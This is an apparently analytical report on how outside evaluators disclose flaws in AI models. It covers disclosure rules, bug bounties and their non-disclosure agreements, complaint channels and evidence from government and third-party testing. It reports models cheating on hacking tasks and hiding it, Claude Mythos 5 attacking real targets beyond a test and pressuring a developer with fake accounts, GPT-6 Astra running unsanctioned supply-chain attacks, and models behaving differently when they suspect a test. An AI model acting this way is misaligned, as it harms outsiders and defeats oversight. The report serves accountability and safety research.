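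The Code does not specify who decides whether the exception applies. The provider will normally decide first, because it runs the disclosure procedure and knows most about its safeguards, but it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing paper. An evaluator who disagrees and publishes anyway risks losing the Code's protection from retaliation. The provider need not ask the AI Office before invoking the exception, though the Office could later find that the provider had misused it. The Code also sets no maximum length for the extension.

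A provider that wants to stop a finding from being published should have to show that publication itself would add to the risk, not just that the flaw is severe. Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that defeats a model's biology filter. Publishing the prompt could help an attacker. Reporting only that the filter failed on 14 of 20 test questions would help much less, and customers and regulators would still learn that the safeguard was weak. An exception for added risk could justify withholding the prompt without blocking the rest of the paper.

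### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

The evaluator Transluce published a disclosure policy in August 2026, as the AEF-1 standard requires. Transluce treats security vulnerabilities differently from what it calls behavioural flaws.

To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must be able to use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible fix must exist. The category includes ordinary security holes and the most severe failures of a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem.

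Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

The reasoning is that criminals can use a universal jailbreak the day it is published, but they gain little from learning that a chatbot encourages delusions. A worried family can use that information to choose another product. If nobody knows how to fix the behaviour, a waiting period only delays the warning.

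The definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might have none, and would then fall outside the definition despite being more dangerous. The policy's exceptions probably cover this case, since they let Transluce withhold details that would do more harm than good, such as instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Transluce may also keep some of its attack prompts secret to check later whether the developer fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples.

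For security vulnerabilities, the policy should rarely conflict with the Code. If Transluce reported a vulnerability on 1 June 2026, its 60 days would end on 31 July, more than two weeks after the Code's usual limit. Behavioural flaws could cause more conflict. If a signatory's disclosure procedure covered every kind of finding and Transluce published one without notice, the signatory could argue that Transluce had lost its protection. Transluce could reply that the Code refers to a procedure for "vulnerability disclosure", which need not cover behavioural flaws such as flattery.

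### What bug bounties pay for

The largest rewards are for ordinary software vulnerabilities. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one can earn up to $172,000 including bonuses. OpenAI's separate safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

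OpenAI and Anthropic both focus their jailbreak rewards on biology. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 in July. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for one that reveals detailed information about biological threats. It also invites reports of jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with hacking, through a separate programme whose announcement mentions no reward.

Google pays up to $30,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google excludes jailbreaks because it does not think a reward programme is the right way to deal with harmful content, and asks people to report such content within the product. Accounts differ on whether Google pays for prompt injection, in which hidden text gives a model unwanted instructions. SecurityWeek lists it as excluded, but Longpre and colleagues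 report that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack are eligible.

| Programme | Main scope | Highest reward | Are jailbreaks eligible? | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software vulnerabilities | $172,000 with bonuses | No, under the July 2024 rules | Possible |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, ways to evade bans | $7,500 | No | The announcement sets no terms |
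| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Yes | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $35,000 | Yes | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix |
| Google, AI products | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse | $30,000 | No | Possible |

None of these programmes reliably pays for evidence of harmful behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who shows that a chatbot deepens users' delusions may demonstrate direct harm but still not qualify, because nobody knows of a discrete fix. The flaw bounties proposed in the 2025 paper would cover such findings, but companies would have to decide how much to pay for evidence of a harmful tendency and who had found it first.

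### Bounties that restrict publication

Anyone who joins Anthropic's jailbreak programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely share or publish the data they submit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied a similar agreement to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

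Suppose a bounty participant reports a universal jailbreak in January and the company fixes it in June. Without permission, she could not tell the public that the safeguard had been broken for five months, or warn another provider whose model might have the same weakness. The bounty could therefore keep other people who could fix the flaw from learning about it.

The companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A working jailbreak and the answers it produces could help someone make a weapon, and publishing the test questions would spoil the test. These reasons do not apply to the date of a report, the time a repair took or the number of successful jailbreaks. An agreement could keep the dangerous details secret permanently and let participants publish the rest after a set period.

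These agreements are also hard to reconcile with the Code, which both companies have signed, because they ban publication permanently and the Code's limit is 30 business days. The companies could argue that bounty participants are not the evaluators whom Measure 3.5 protects, or that universal jailbreaks fall under the exception. The first argument is plausible if the companies run their bounties separately from evaluator access. But if a company gave outsiders access to its least protected models only through such a bounty, it would defeat the purpose of the limit.

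### When the provider does not answer

The AI Office has opened three channels for complaints, and promises to treat the information confidentially. The European Commission describes who can use each:

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches of the AI Act by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the Act |
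| Downstream channel | Providers that build AI systems on general-purpose models | Breaches by the providers of those models |

A doctoral student whose report OpenAI ignored could probably use only the Complaint Tool. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, but the student would have to allege a breach of the Act, and a jailbreak does not prove one. The Commission also describes the tool as one for complaints about AI systems, whereas the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to the model. A company that builds products on the model has a channel for complaints about those duties. The student could still write to the Office, with no guarantee of a reply.

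The Office's advisory Scientific Panel can prompt an evaluation by raising an alert, but the Commission's list of tools includes no way for the public to contact the panel. Researchers could try to persuade a member, but that is easier for those who already know one.

For security vulnerabilities, cybersecurity bodies are often a better choice. CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports about any company's product and can contact other companies that may be affected. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires each member state to designate a response team that takes reports from anyone, anonymously on request, and can mediate with the company. These bodies know how to handle a leak of customers' files but may be less able to help someone who reports that a model gives biased medical advice. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept a wider range of problems, but they cannot make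 a provider respond.

If none of these routes works, the researcher can publish.

### Publishing early or holding back

Whether to report a flaw privately or publish it immediately depends largely on whether publicity would speed up the repair more than it would raise the rate of harm. Suppose a flaw causes ten cases of harm a week while few people know about it. If a researcher reports it privately and the provider takes 12 weeks to fix it, the flaw causes 120 cases. If she publishes immediately, the embarrassed provider might fix it in four weeks, but attackers would also learn of it. Publishing would be worse if they raised the harm to 50 cases a week, for a total of 200, but better if they only doubled it, for a total of 80.

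Publicizing a model's tendency to flatter its users attracts no attackers and may put people on their guard, so early publication looks better even if it speeds up the repair only slightly. But publishing a jailbreak that nobody can fix causes extra harm with no clear end. The case for withholding details is therefore strongest when there is no patch to wait for, which makes a fixed publication deadline hard to apply.

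Those who favour early publication argue that private reports are easy to ignore. Shayne Longpre told Stanford HAI that developers sometimes receive reports of flaws in discreet emails "never to be seen again". In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security described dozens of vulnerabilities in software that uses the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the five vulnerabilities the firm had identified publicly had fixes, while many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have led to the five fixes, or the fixes may have come first, since researchers often wait for a fix before they publish.

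Those who favor withholding details point out that an attacker needs only to copy a published prompt, and that the same prompt may work on other models whose makers don't know about it. With an open-weight model, the provider cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. Even then, a researcher can publish how often the safeguard failed and which kinds of request got through, and give the prompts only to companies that can use them to protect their models.

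## Do outside evaluators find what providers miss, and do the flaws get fixed?

Most reports of flaws stay private, so the evidence on whether outside testing works comes from a few cases that companies, government institutes and METR have published. In some of these cases, outsiders found weaknesses in products that the company had already tested. Few accounts include how long a repair took, and even fewer include whether it lasted.

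### Two government institutes and two companies

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of voluntary work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The clearest result comes from tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product and continued testing it after release. It found two new security vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made both vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked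 about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

OpenAI's own testers had presumably missed these flaws, since the company calls them novel. The attack required knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI, so a company that tests for each kind of weakness separately could easily overlook it.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, internal policies, and the chains of thought from the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week.

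Anthropic gave both institutes similar access, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They received early versions of its classifiers, a list of weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and models with all, some or none of their safeguards. They could also see how a classifier scored each attempt, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had helped. They found several universal jailbreaks and other ways to disguise harmful requests.

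| Testing | Flaws reported | Company's response | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | 2 | Fixed both | Within one business day |
| AISI on OpenAI's biology safeguards | More than a dozen detailed reports | Changes to products, enforcement and classifiers | Not published |
| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers | No count | Patches, better detection and one redesign | Not published |

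Anthropic restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attacks, because blocking one universal jailbreak would have left related attacks open.

Both accounts come from the companies whose products had the flaws. AISI and NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, confirmed the work but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The testers also had advantages that malicious users lack, and OpenAI points out that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for such users to discover. These advantages make outside testing efficient, but they also mean that the number of reports overstates the number of easy attacks.

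### Do the repairs last?

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards again after each round of improvements, which is better evidence of a fix than a company's own statement. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, finding a universal attack by the end took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems, found that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40 times. If the earlier model took ten minutes, the later one would take under seven hours, which is less than a working day for an expert. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies. The figure also doesn't show how much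 of the increase came from outside testing and how much from work the companies would have done anyway.

Outside evaluators can compare models from different companies more easily than a provider's own staff, who rarely have deep access to competitors' models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that AISI gave five leading models hacking tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. A provider that found cheating only in its own model might blame its own training, but the same result in five models suggests a more general cause.

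Some kinds of flaw return in later models. After the summer's break-ins, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside a test's permitted scope. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Another AI model simulated everything Astra encountered, so no one was harmed. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity, so customers may never see this behaviour, but they depend on the filters to prevent it.

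#### Reports that lead nowhere

Public bounties could provide much better data on fixes, because a company that runs one knows how many reports it received, accepted and acted on. Anthropic writes that its bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find more complex weaknesses, but it gives no numbers for either. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biology safeguards in three campaigns. Without a count of valid reports and repairs, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what this testing achieved.

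Measuring how often flaws get fixed requires checking rejected reports as well as accepted ones. Suppose a company receives 500 reports, each describing one flaw, accepts 50 as valid and fixes 45. It can truthfully say it fixed 90% of the flaws it accepted as valid. But if it wrongly rejected another 20 reports, it fixed only 64% of the valid flaws reported. Detecting such errors would require someone independent to recheck a sample of the rejections.

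Companies have little reason to publicise reports they ignored, so evidence of ignored reports usually comes from the people who sent them. Alt Security, for example, complained that many of its private reports about the Model Context Protocol had not led to fixes. This shows that long delays occur, but not how common they are for reports about models, because the vulnerabilities were in ordinary software.

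### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, an AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 exposed dangerous behaviour and also affected people outside the test. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

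If every run was equally likely to go wrong, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Anthropic already knew its models could break into outside systems. It had disclosed three such incidents five days before AISI published its report. AISI's test added a measured rate and a set-up that researchers could repeat safely in simulation. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

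Anthropic had found the first three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

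The fourth incident had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's own files for about seven months. Anthropic found it itself, but might not have done so without having to prepare for METR's review. A list of flaws reported by outsiders would omit this benefit of outside review.

An outside evaluation partner also contributed to the problem. It had built all four tests, and a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

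### Correcting Anthropic's own account

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report corrected what the company had told the public. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

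METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". On that indicator, Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, but a reader would have taken it as reassurance that the factor was clearly below two, when Anthropic itself was unsure.

METR then made its own estimate for October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.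 The estimate is too uncertain, and too late, to prove the August sentence wrong. The correction rests on the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's report.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but outsiders were more surprised. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted acceleration by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Much of the difference came from data on unreleased models, which tests of public products could not have provided.

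Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) thought the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the size of the sample and the wording of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account.

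Both reviews appeared about three months after the reports they assessed. A customer who relied on the February report had no such warning about its evidence until May.

METR's reviews also vary in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, in which case the public might never have learnt that the review existed. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

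### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed outside test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this kind of change as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI systems.

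In its own tests, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity to try to measure whether the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's method linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

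If a model behaves better when it detects a test, evaluators could greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the cases it classifies as real, but in only 2% of those it classifies as likely tests. If it classifies 96% of an evaluator's cases as likely tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in fewer than 3% of cases and may conclude that the model is fairly safe.

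The error can also go in the other direction, because a model may behave worse if it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

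Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models did better because they were trained better or because they recognized the test. The test results can support either explanation.

A model may behave safely in a test only because it has detected the test. This can mislead providers as well as outside evaluators, but a provider's staff can look inside the model for signs that it has detected the test. Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators no right to do this, so they may find it harder to tell whether a model is actually safe.

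### Repetition or an independent check?

A sceptic could argue that outside testing mostly repeats what companies have already done. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026), for example, reports tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, although a set-up error had given them extra access at the start. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The result supported the "Critical" rating for hacking ability that OpenAI had already given the two newer models. METR likewise agreed with the main conclusions of Anthropic's risk reports, and the most important figures in its correction came from Anthropic's own files.

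The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent count against the strong version of this argument. Even when outsiders only confirm a result, the confirmation can be useful because a company has an interest in how people judge its models. It is most useful when the claim favours the company. OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating how dangerous its models were, so AISI's agreement was less useful than an equally thorough test of a claim that a model was safe would have been. The dispute over "less than two" concerned a reassuring statement, and a reader of the public report could not have found the problem.

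Readers cannot fully check an independent evaluator's claim if the evidence stays secret. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions meant readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public still received a second opinion from people who had seen the evidence.

The published cases are also a poor sample for settling the disagreement, because companies usually decide which evaluators to admit and which collaborations to write about. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might not give AISI new models to test, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. The published cases can't include anything AISI would have found in models it did not receive.

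#### A study that could decide

None of these cases compares outsiders with an equally well-resourced team inside the provider. In a better study, the provider's own team would first test a model and give a sealed list of the flaws it found to a third party, such as the AI Office. A second team from the provider and a team of outsiders would then test the same version without seeing the list, with the same time, access and budget. Judges who did not know which team had reported each flaw would check whether it was real and rate its severity.

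The extra company team is essential, because almost any additional testers will find something new. Suppose the original team finds 40 flaws and the other two find 30 each:

| | Extra company team | Outside team |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 30 | 30 |
| Already on the sealed list | 24 | 12 |
| New flaws | 6 | 18 |
| Estimated total number of flaws in the model | 50 | 100 |
| Estimated number that remain undiscovered | 4 | 42 |

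The estimated total comes from a method that biologists use to count animals. If the outsiders find 30 flaws, including 12 of the 40 already on the list, they have found 30% of the listed flaws. If they are equally good at finding the others, their 30 flaws are 30% of the total, so the total is 100. The company's extra team produces a lower estimate, perhaps because colleagues with the same training tend to look in the same places. A company that relied on this lower estimate would think it had found nearly all the flaws.

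If the two columns were similar over many models, the sceptics would be right about the discovery of flaws. Independence could still make companies' claims more accurate, so the study would have to test that separately. A lottery would choose which sections of each company's risk reports outsiders would review, and the company would learn the result before writing the reports. A panel with access to the full records would later count the errors and misleading statements in the first draft and the published version of every section. If the first drafts of the selected sections had fewer errors than the others, that would show that the prospect of review makes companies more careful. Any further improvement in the published versions would reflect the reviewers' corrections.

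The testers would also have to test again after one month, after three months and when the next model came out. They would use both the original attacks and variations they had kept from the company.

Companies may be reluctant to let anyone compare their staff with outsiders in this way. A more modest version would need no new testing. A company can check each outside report against its internal list of flaws, and could record how many reports were new, how many it rejected and how long each repair took. The AI Office could ask signatories for those numbers in its next request for information.
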